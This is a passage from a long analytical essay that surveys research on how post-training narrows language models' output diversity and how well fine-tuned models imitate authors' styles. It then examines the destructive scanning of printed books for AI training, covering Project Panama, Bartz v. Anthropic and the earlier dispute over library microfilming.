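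Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer familiar text, and that this preference is a fundamental cause of narrowing. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and trust what is easy to read. To test the idea, they used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked which answer in each pair a base model assigned the higher probability.

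Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. An answer's chance of being preferred rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the gap in probability between it and its rival moved from one standard deviation against it to one standard deviation in its favour. In a second check across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52 to 62 per cent of the time.

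This is reasonable evidence of a tilt, but it doesn't show how much narrowing the tilt causes. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance, so the more probable answer may sometimes be the better written one. The main dataset covers general requests for help, whereas the theory matters most for jokes and stories. The team also estimated α from an answer's average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 directly into the formula doesn't give the correct exponent.

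Models now do some of the rating, so assistants that write predictably could in principle reward predictable writing in the next assistant, creating a loop. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found little sign that post-training drives such a loop. Post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed which writing they rated highly.

Once sharpening is in the parameters, a user may be unable to undo it. In the river example, a temperature of 2 would exactly reverse the effect of reward training with α equal to β. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and more than 94 per cent of answers named the same option. For some prompts, the favourite led by more than 14 on a natural-logarithm scale, which means odds of more than about 1.2 million to one. A temperature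 of 2 would reduce a lead of 14 to 7, leaving odds of about 1,100 to one. Temperature also affects every token, including those that keep a sentence coherent, which helps explain why so many of the book reviews written at a setting of 1.5 were garbled.

### Tracing the loss through Olmo 3

The Allen Institute released versions of Olmo 3 from every stage of its training, so researchers can see at which stage variety is lost. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all built from the same base model. The Think versions reason step by step before they answer, and the Instruct versions answer directly. Both first learn to imitate example answers, then train on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally go through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers according to their results.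 The RL-Zero versions skip the first two stages.

The team generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and summaries to stories and contested questions. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the average change in diversity at each stage across the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

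| Line | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The largest drop in both supervised lines comes at the imitation stage, before the model has trained on anybody's preferences. This counts against the theory that raters' taste is the main cause, but it fits the mathematics of prediction well, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as training on the corpus. If 98 per cent of the metaphors for time in the example answers are rivers, the model will learn to use rivers for 98 per cent of its own. Only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million worked answers that Think trained on. Raters' taste could still have contributed indirectly, if preference training had already narrowed the models that wrote the examples.

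The Instruct line supports this account. It started from the Think model that had just finished imitation and was then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. On the median task it regained 40 per cent of the diversity that Think had lost. The preference stage then removed nearly all the gain, and the two lines ended at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and the diversity did not come back, so the loss lies in the parameters rather than the reasoning format.

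Among 16 stories, the effective number of distinct ones fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both Think and Instruct after post-training. The wording became more varied, however, and for Think a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge also preferred the stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

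Beating a base model is easy, since base models often stray from the task. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and Instruct had been trained on answers from the closely related GPT-4.1. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that model judges favour related models. This bias cannot fully explain the wins, because Think learned from other companies' models and won just as often.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the decline in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was 83 per cent for following detailed instructions, between 57 and 64 per cent for mathematics, and less than 10 per cent for one of the two programming tests. Stories can't be analysed this way because nobody can say which of the missing plots were errors.

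These figures may understate the loss. The team sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is recommended for the base model. In the river example, a temperature of 0.6 alone would raise the probability of "river" to 93 per cent, so the base model probably had more variety to lose than the team measured. The results also come from one family of models at one size, and the Think and Instruct lines differ in more than the breadth of their examples.

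Other models lose variety at different stages. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor of models, which is the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among. They found that post-training cut it to between a half and a fifth of the base model's value. In story-writing tests on the earlier OLMo 2, imitation reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3 per cent, and preference training reduced it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent for imitation.

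Small changes in the branching factor compound over a sentence. In another set of models, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after imitation and to 2.17 after preference training. Over ten tokens, that is a drop from about 1.2 million effective continuations (4.05¹⁰) to about 2,300 (2.17¹⁰). Many of the lost continuations would have been paraphrases of one another, so the number of ideas did not necessarily fall as steeply.

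### Evidence that the favourites were there before

Fortier and colleagues agree that the narrowing appears early in post-training but argue that base models already contain it. They gave the 100 requests from the Hivemind study to four models at successive stages. After the imitation stage, the average similarity between a model's answers was 0.71 to 0.81. The later stages raised it only to 0.81 to 0.84.

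To test whether the imitation stage had created this similarity or exposed it, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general example answers, plus 30 metaphors to teach it the pattern of calling one thing another. None of the 30 used the five test topics or the comparisons under study. When asked for a hundred metaphors on each topic, the model still clearly favoured certain comparisons for most topics, including a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. Since the examples did not contain these pairings, the model had presumably learned them from its corpus.

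The team then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When they added the comparison the model already used most often, its share rose to between 48 and 92 per cent. When they added the model's sixth most common comparison, its share reached only 1 to 12 per cent. The model did not start using metaphors based on food. For example, it was trained on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon" in every pass through the data, but it continued to compare time to a river.

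Fortier and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that this kind of training can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. In their next experiment, the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in a training set of about a thousand examples, which is less than 1 per cent of the set. An implausible comparison therefore needs more repetition than a plausible one, but a developer could still introduce it with very little data.

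They also tested base models directly. Given a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time"), Llama 3.1 8B produced varied comparisons, from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening, it compared time to a river in 87 per cent of cases. With the same words in front, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent of cases. Well-known examples had a similar effect on Llama, which compared time to a river in 82 per cent of cases after three familiar metaphors on other subjects, but in only 27 per cent after three less conventional ones. Most of its other answers after the less conventional examples were spread over 26 different comparisons.

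Yang and colleagues found much the same with longer answers. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write most of the text, but a small assistant model supplied the next word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. These words, most of them near the beginning of an answer, sharply reduced the base model's branching factor.

### How the two findings fit together

The river example shows how post-training can cause the loss even if the narrow answers were already in the base model. Suppose the corpus contains equal numbers of two kinds of page. On pages of stock phrases, 90 per cent of the metaphors for time are rivers. On literary pages only 10 per cent are, and in each case the fifty rare metaphors share the rest equally. Over the whole corpus, "river" then has a share of

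0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

and each rare metaphor has 0.01, exactly as before. If post-training teaches the model always to answer as though it were writing a page of stock phrases, "river" rises to 90 per cent, even if the model forgets nothing that it learned from the literary pages.

On this reading, Fortier and colleagues showed that a short prompt can bring out the stock-phrase page in a base model, and Karouzos and colleagues measured what happens when post-training makes such a page the default. The two groups disagree about the remedy. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied example answers would help much, while the recovery in the Instruct line suggests they do. But that recovery was lost in the preference stage, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that broader examples delay the loss without changing how much variety is left at the end. They think raising that final level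 would require changing the training algorithm.

The Karouzos results give little support to blaming the corpus for the loss of variety. The base model had trained on the whole corpus and was still the most varied on average. Its variety fell when developers trained it on a much smaller set of answers, many of them written by other models. On this evidence, an author whose metaphors never appear in a chatbot's stories has more reason to object to the use of those answers than to the use of her book.

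The Fortier results suggest that more of the convergence comes from the corpus, since a base model has nowhere else to learn that time is a river. But they do not show that the model simply repeats whatever is most common in its corpus. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that a comparison's frequency in the corpus was not enough to predict which one a model would favour. They report this in a single sentence and acknowledge that they did not study the corpora directly, so the finding is tentative. The convergence may also not come entirely from human writing, because recent corpora contain chatbot answers copied onto the web. An opening such as "Sure! Happy to help." may steer a base model towards those pages. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because it had seen more text of this kind. Repeating the test on a base model whose corpus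 ended before chatbots became popular would help settle this.

Researchers have searched the training data for one set of words that recur in models' stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the 20,000 stories. More than half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

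The name "Elias" is about 900 times more frequent in these stories than in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. One of the four models was a version of Olmo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source in its training data. "Elias" appears 4 times per million words in the fiction from its pretraining corpus, 53 times in the stories used for post-training, and 2,428 times in the stories that the four models wrote. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, only 3,053, or 3.8 per cent, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 per cent in the examples the model was trained to imitate, 8.0 per cent among the preferred answers in preference pairs, and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data.

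A simple preference for common words cannot explain this, because raising probabilities to a power leaves them in the same order. It can make the most common name more common, but it cannot lift a rare name above the rest. Either a bare request for a story already made Elias a likely choice, or post-training rewarded these stories for some other quality. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that this quality could be safety. Many of the other post-training stories were fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contained adult material, and a model that learns to avoid both may default to the lighthouse keeper. The two researchers have not yet tested this.

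## Can a model still write like one particular author?

A model trained further on an author's books can imitate that author's style in a short passage better than trained human imitators can. Prompting for the style works much less well. The success of further training is the strongest evidence against the claim that distinctive features are gone, because it shows that a model with a narrow default style can also write in others. It does not show that the model had kept those styles from its original corpus.

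### Models against trained writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to write afresh. They earned $75 for each excerpt they wrote and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

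For 30 of the authors, all living, the team also tried *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised set of texts. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. For each author, they then trained a separate version of GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the passages. The training data did not include the contest passages.

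Readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original. The 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The other judges were 516 general readers with college degrees. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the model's excerpt, with the study's odds ratios in brackets.

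| Readers | Style, prompting | Style, fine-tuning | Quality, prompting | Quality, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29 (0.16) | 74 (8.16) | 27 (0.13) | 58 (1.87) |
| General readers | 51 (1.06) | 80 (16.65) | 57 (1.82) | 70 (5.42) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability p, the odds ratio divides the model's odds of winning by the human's:

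[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means the model won about three comparisons in four, not eight in nine. The percentages for prompting in the table come from this formula.

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both style and quality. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. For 29 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned model's style more than half the time. However, the result for each author depends on a single excerpt from that author's fine-tuned model.

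The models beat other imitators, which is a lower standard than matching the authors themselves. The test also covers only some of a book's distinctive features. A 450-word passage can show voice, rhythm and vocabulary but not the structure of a novel, and the summaries supplied the events. GPT-4o corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned models' excerpts before readers saw them, which may have raised the excerpts' quality scores.

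### What word counts reveal

Stylometry, the statistical study of style, offers a check that doesn't depend on readers' taste. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) traces its modern form to work on the *Federalist Papers*, which showed that common grammatical words carry a stable sign of authorship whatever the topic. Such *function words* include "the", "of" and "but". A standard measure, Burrows's Delta, compares how often two sets of texts use each of n common words:

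Delta = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which a text's use of word i differs from the average. Suppose novels use "but" five times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of one. If Edith Marrow, the invented novelist, uses it seven times and an imitation uses it 5.5 times, their z-scores are 2 and 0.5, and the word adds 1.5 to the sum. A low average difference over many words suggests that the two texts share an author. Word counts are less reliable when texts are very short or from different genres, so researchers also look at sentence structure.

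*Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts* (Pawłowski and Walkowiak, 2026) applied a related method to 744 passages of twentieth-century fiction in French by 22 authors. Five models summarised the passages, then wrote new stories from the summaries in each author's style. Software guessed the author of each text from the five most similar texts. Using the 100 most frequent words, it was right for 73 per cent of the human passages but only 29 per cent of the imitations. Using 5,000 words, it was right for 89 per cent of the human passages and 86 per cent of the imitations.

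The most likely reason for the jump is that the first hundred words are mostly function words, while the longer list includes names, places and subject matter, which the models had been given in the summaries. The software's accuracy in identifying whether a human or a particular model had written a text fell from 82 per cent with 100 words to 42 per cent with 5,000. The imitations therefore reproduced the authors' subjects but kept much of the models' own grammar. The 86 per cent may also overstate how well the models imitated the authors, because all five worked from the same passages, and a text's closest matches may have been other retellings of the same scene.

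Newer models also struggle to imitate ordinary people. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers and asked them to review another product in the same style. They scored the results with software trained to recognise authorship, which places two reviews by the same person 0.20 apart on average and two by different people 0.37 apart. A generated review passed as the customer's own if its distance from the customer's writing was below about 0.26. For five of the models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, between 0 and 2.5 per cent of reviews passed.

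Gemini 3 Pro passed the style test 32.5 per cent of the time, but largely by copying from the samples. Under the simpler of two prompts, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between the customers' own reviews. The other prompt, which prohibited copying, still produced 690. In one case, the model reused a customer's complaint about convincing "fitbit" to add a feature, changing only "fitbit" to "the developers".

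Models imitate even famous authors imperfectly. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked three older models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The imitations were close to the originals in readability and sentence complexity, but a classifier could still tell them apart using only eight features. The most useful feature was how predictable the text was to another language model. The human writing was more variable, which fits the evidence that post-training sharpens a model's probabilities. *Beyond the surface* reports a similar result for GPT-4o's imitations of Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley, which captured surface features but still resembled the model's ordinary prose.

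All four of these studies used prompting, so they agree with the expert readers and don't contradict the results for fine-tuning. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) suggests that fine-tuned models also imitate an author's grammar. Models fine-tuned on nineteenth-century novelists produced sentences whose structures closely followed each novelist's pattern. Adjusting all of a model's parameters reproduced the style more faithfully than adjusting only a small number. But the team measured accuracy with a classifier it had fine-tuned itself, and the models wrote sentences rather than chapters.

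### Recovering variety in general

Fine-tuning a model on one author makes it write like that author, but doesn't make its answers more varied for everyone else. Rewording a request can make answers more varied, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for metaphors. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that changing the sampling settings often fails to recover meaningful variety.

In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for, say, five answers and the probability of each, instead of one answer. Zhang and colleagues, who traced narrowing to raters' taste for the familiar, reason that a narrowed model asked for one joke gives its most likely joke, but asked for several with probabilities, it gives its most likely *set*, which should resemble the range it learned from the corpus. In one test, the model continued a story from the words "Without a goodbye". With ordinary requests, all three examples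 began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving a cold side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, one was about an email from a friend, one about the last star going out and one about a disc jockey collapsing at work.

The method raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In poems by a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, it kept 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 23.8 per cent for ordinary requests. This is good evidence that post-training hides some variety without deleting it, since the method adds no new data and does not change the model's parameters.

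Part of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes 1.83 for ordinary requests, 2.93 when the model wrote a list, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities. For poems and stories, the probabilities accounted for more of the gain.

Developers can also reward variety during training. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* describes DivPO, a form of preference training that marks rare answers as preferred and common ones as rejected. Its inventors reported more varied personas and creative writing.

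The teaching study tested other remedies on mathematics problems and essay feedback. For frontier models, the researchers used verbalized sampling and a prompt asking for 20 answers that "represent diverse instructional values". They trained two small open models either to imitate human-written examples or to prefer those examples to a model's answers. Neither kind of training directly rewarded variety.

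The table shows the percentage by which the outputs remained more similar to one another than human-written texts were. Self-BLEU measures how much texts share short word sequences. The recalculated figures are simple averages of the paper's scores for each model and task.

| Remedy | Self-BLEU, as stated | Self-BLEU, recalculated | Embeddings, as stated | Embeddings, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
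| Diversity prompts (frontier models) | 66.2 | 30 | 27.3 | 14 |
| Imitating human examples (small models) | 78.3 | 90 | 30.0 | 29 |
| Preferring human examples (small models) | 81.9 | 82 | 37.6 | 38 |

The paper's headline figure of 66.2 per cent, which covers the two diversity prompts together, looks too high. In the detailed scores, no frontier model exceeded the human level of Self-BLEU by more than about 52 per cent after either prompt. The prompts seem to have closed more of the gap in wording than the paper concludes.

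The remedies improved the content of the lessons less. Computation problems fell from 81 to 64 per cent of the models' output, compared with 49 per cent of the human-written problems. Problems that involve analysing an argument or connecting two representations stayed about as rare as before. In mathematics, between a quarter and a half of the frontier models' improvement in Self-BLEU disappeared once the researchers masked names, numbers and variables. A remedy can therefore improve Self-BLEU by putting new numbers into the same exercise.

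### Was the style already in the model?

Fine-tuning might bring out a style that the model learned from its original corpus, or it might teach the style from the new copy of the books. In step 3 of their argument, the critics claim that training loses a book's peculiar features. That step is wrong for these authors if the style was already in the model, but if the new data supplied it, the style survived because somebody still had the books.

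The best evidence that models store more than they normally show is about their memory of books' wording. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models only on the works of Haruki Murakami, and the models then reproduced more text from 51 books by other authors. The models must have learned that extra text in earlier training. But a model could remember an author's famous sentences without retaining the stylistic habits it would need to write new ones.

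*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the other explanation. The researchers trained models on the works of individual authors after replacing everything except the function words with a marker. The models still learned patterns specific to the author in five of eight cases. A model can evidently learn at least part of a writer's style from that writer's books alone.

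The contest with trained writers fits both explanations. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between a model's success and the amount of text they used for fine-tuning, which ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Murakami. Two books might be enough either to teach the model a style or to bring out one it had already learned. Every training example also named the author, which could have activated what the model already associated with that name.

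Fine-tuning may also have worked partly by removing the chatbot's own habits. Without fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link between the detector's score for how machine-like an excerpt was and how often expert readers chose it. With fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3 per cent, which was not clearly different from zero.

A direct test would start with two base models whose corpora differ only in that one lacks a particular author's books. Researchers would give both the same post-training, fine-tune both on n pages by the author, and score their imitations on new subjects. The quantity of interest is

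G(n) = F_with(n) − F_without(n)

where F is the score for style. If G is clearly positive when n is small, the first model had a head start, and part of the style was stored. If G stays near zero, the new pages supplied it. The researchers would also have to decide whether to remove reviews and imitations of the author from the second corpus, since these could teach some of the style too.

Training two large models for one novelist would be expensive. A cheaper test could adapt the Murakami experiment by fine-tuning a model on one novelist and then asking it to imitate others by name. Some of these novelists would have books in the corpus, and the rest would have published their first book after its cut-off date. Fine-tuning should improve the imitations of both groups by removing the model's clichés, so only a larger improvement for the first group would suggest that the model had stored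 those novelists' styles.

### Does imitation preserve the author?

Even a perfect imitation can help or harm the author. It may help by keeping the author's way of writing in use, as pupils in a workshop keep a painter's style alive. The user also has to name the author, so the name and the style stay linked at least until the request is made. Someone who enjoys the result may go on to read the author's books.

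On the unfavourable reading, imitation can preserve an author's distinctive features but lose their provenance, because whoever publishes the output may leave out the author's name. Imitation is also cheap. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text at $81, while the writers in their study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The raw text would still need a good deal of editing to become a novel. They argue that such imitations could compete with the author's own books, although copyright law protects an author's expression and not her style.

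Neither reading is much help to an author whom nobody remembers. Fine-tuning a model on *The Saltmarsh Road* might enable it to write like Edith Marrow, but only someone who knew of the novel and had a copy could do that.

The existing study doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because its judges did not know where the excerpts came from and nobody recorded what they read afterwards. An experiment could give one group of readers an unlabelled imitation, a second group the same text labelled as a model's imitation of a named author, and a third group an unrelated passage. Some weeks later, researchers would check how many people in each group could name the author and how many had borrowed or bought one of the books. If both imitations led more people to the books than the unrelated passage did, imitation would be helping to preserve the author. If only the labelled one did, the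 harm would come from leaving out the author's name, which a publisher could add. If readers of the labelled imitation could name the author but were less likely to seek out the books, the imitation would be replacing them, and a label would not be enough to prevent that.

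## Is turning a book into training data comparable to destroying it?

The comparison fits best when a company cuts up the last copy of a book, scans it, pulps the paper and lets nobody else read the scan. Press reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that this was happening, but their evidence was weak. Companies have certainly cut up millions of ordinary books, but they did so before any training, to get the text cheaply. Training itself doesn't remove any copies, so the claim that a book was destroyed has to depend on what happened to the paper or on whether people stop reading the book.

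### Project Panama

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first filled its digital library by downloading more than seven million book files from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup's order in a lawsuit that three authors brought in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The company later grew uneasy about the legal risk of training on these files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, and his team began buying printed books in bulk from distributors and retailers.

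The two sides agreed on what happened next. Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of printed books, many of them used. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and searchable text. The contractors also scanned the covers of paperbacks. Anthropic made its own catalogue of the books and planned to keep the files "forever".

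Court papers unsealed in January 2026 revealed the project's name and the company's wish for secrecy. Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, quotes the *Washington Post*'s report on an internal planning document, which describes Project Panama as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and adds, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

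The scale is less certain because the final count is blacked out in the papers. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on books, and that contractors' proposals mentioned converting between 500,000 and two million books in six months. Commentators who say Anthropic pulped two million books are using the top of a contractor's proposed range.

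An Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company buys books through ordinary commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*). That is compatible with pulping millions of ordinary books. It also leaves open what counts as rare, since a forgotten monograph from 1980 may be scarce without being antiquarian or worth much money.

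Amazon also scans books this way. In *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, Maiberg (2026) describes how a bookseller hid an Apple tracking device in one book from an anonymous order of about 1,000. The book went through Wisconsin to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut off bindings and scanned the pages. Amazon said only that it buys books to "develop and improve" its products and services. In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, a worker there recalls loose pages from different books being thrown into large boxes together after scanning, so nobody could have reassembled a book.

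### Why discarding the paper helped in court

Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated files was not. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a different reason: "The print original was destroyed. One replaced the other." *From Books to Bots* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this replacement a key consideration in the ruling.

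Alsup started from the right of anyone who buys a book to dispose of that copy as they like. Anthropic could have kept the paper copy in its library, so the only question was whether it could keep a digital file instead. He concluded that it could, because saving space and making a book searchable do not affect its creative content. The number of copies had not grown, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had received one.

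This does not mean that the company had to pulp the books to stay within the law. Alsup called the scanning "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in earlier cases, including those on home video recording and Google Books, which had increased the number of copies. A company that kept the paper books would still have had an argument, though a weaker one. SmarterArticles concludes that the cheapest way to scan a book is now also the legally safest, which gives companies a reason to pulp books they could have spared.

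Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement "specifically over" pirated books, as Washington Monthly puts it, not over the pulping. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. People confused the two stories because of their timing. A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, and SmarterArticles traces the outcry over pulping to a post on X six days later, to which Elon Musk replied. Dozens of outlets rewrote the story within three days, and a reader who saw both stories in the same week could easily have thought the payment was a penalty for destroying books.

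### Did anyone pulp a last copy?

The most serious claim that summer was that companies were destroying the only surviving copies of some works. Chung's *AI labs buy, scan, shred millions of rare books* (News.com.au, 2026) reported concerns about "the last remaining copies of out-of-print texts". It quotes an unnamed bookseller who disliked seeing uncommon books pulped but said the sales had cleared stock that was unlikely to sell otherwise. TechRadar's *A cultural crime against humanity* called the loss far worse than that of the Library of Alexandria, citing booksellers who said that some of the books sent for scanning survived in very few copies. By August, campaign groups were warning of the loss of "rare or final copies", according to the OECD's *AI Companies Accused of Destroying Books for Model Training, Prompting FTC Scrutiny* (2026).

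SmarterArticles found almost no verifiable sourcing for the claim that a destroyed book was "the last copy", as distinct from one of "very few copies". The way the buyers seem to choose books also counts against that claim. Hyland (2026), in *Destructive scanning and the 'fair use' doctrine*, reports that Irish booksellers received orders that mixed agricultural implements in eighteenth-century Africa with marriage litigation in medieval England. Booksellers suspect that the buyers are working through lists of ISBNs, the numbers that identify published editions. FlowingData quotes Maiberg's report that one bookseller's very large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN. Publishers adopted ISBNs only around 1970, so a buyer who relies on them will not find an eighteenth-century edition.

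The one order list that a bookseller has shared with the press fits this pattern. Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian dealer in the Netherlands, received a request for 3,001 titles and gave the spreadsheet to *Fortune*. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, and the request did not mention AI. Dataconomy's *Anthropic trashed millions of books to train its AI* (2025) notes that the court documents do not indicate that Anthropic destroyed rare books.

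But a book can have an ISBN and still be scarce. One bookseller quoted in Fine Books & Collections' *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* looked at what bulk buyers had ordered and cancelled orders for several books they considered "too rare/important/cool to potentially be destroyed". The Amazon worker also thought that some of the books in the warehouse might be rare, but did not name any.

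Derek Walker, an Edinburgh bookseller, explained to the BBC why a book's rarity on the market is a poor guide to how much its destruction would matter. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo's *Used Booksellers Are Racking Up Huge Sales*, he imagined a recent academic text printed in 100 copies, 75 of them already in libraries. Copies would seldom come up for sale, yet pulping one would be no great loss. Walker has also sold the only known surviving copy of an eighteenth-century edition. He gave it as an example of a book that would be a serious loss if a buyer who pulps books got hold of it, though retellings can make it sound as if it was destroyed for scanning.

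Proving that a last copy has been destroyed would require a record of the sale, evidence that the buyer cut up the book, and a search of library catalogues that found no other copy. Evidence of the cutting is the hardest to get because online marketplaces hide the names of bulk buyers. Maiberg obtained part of that evidence for one book by using a tracker. A last copy could be lost, and this becomes more likely as more companies buy books this way, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

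### The dispute over microfilm

American libraries once cut up books to preserve their contents. Many books of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries are on acidic paper that turns brittle, and from 1986 the Commission on Preservation and Access coordinated the microfilming of more than half a million volumes. Staff usually cut off the spine, photographed the loose pages and threw them away. The bibliographer G. Thomas Tanselle counts this practice among "the latest forms of book burning" in *Texts and artifacts in the electronic era*, an essay he first published in 1993 and later revised.

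He argued that a physical copy carries evidence that its text does not. Scholars examine copies to learn how printers set the type, corrected the proofs and ran the press, and copies of a single edition often differ. If the printer of *The Saltmarsh Road*, Edith Marrow's invented novel, had corrected a word on page 143 halfway through the 1894 print run, some copies would have one word and some the other. A scan of one copy would preserve one reading without showing that the other existed. The binding, layout and leaf size are also evidence of the taste of the time and of how the book struck its first readers.

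Tanselle did not object to copying itself. He looked forward to having a vast range of texts on his screen, and he recommended a camera that could photograph a book opened to only 60 degrees. But he noticed that once a book had been filmed, some librarians felt free to discard their own copies of it. A good public scan could likewise lead to the loss of more paper copies than the one cut apart to make it, whereas a company's secret scan cannot have this effect because no librarian can rely on it.

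The novelist Nicholson Baker made the quarrel widely known with *Double Fold* (2001). The title refers to a test in which a librarian folds the corner of a page to see how brittle the paper is. Baker thought that books people could still use were failing the test. "There has been no apocalypse of paper," he wrote, and he suspected that libraries' real aim was to free up shelves. He also complained that the microfilm was often poor, and that filming projects missed many of the editions that big-city newspapers printed each day.

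Richard Cox answered Baker on behalf of archivists in *Don't Fold Up* (2001). He admits that microfilming produced bad images and that its promoters overstated some of their arguments. He mainly objects that Baker seems to want everything saved in its original form, when archivists cannot even examine all the records that reach them. Institutions with limited money also have to look after digital records and the government files needed to hold officials to account. He agrees that libraries could keep both originals and copies if somebody paid for it.

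This is a strong reply to Tanselle, who wanted books preserved "in as many copies as possible", but it helps an AI company much less. Cox was defending *selection*, in which a trained person considers what an item is and decides whether it deserves the space. The Amazon worker had heard that staff scanned barcodes to check whether the company needed a book and to weed out duplicates. That keeps the company from cutting the same edition twice, but it does not show whether any library has another copy.

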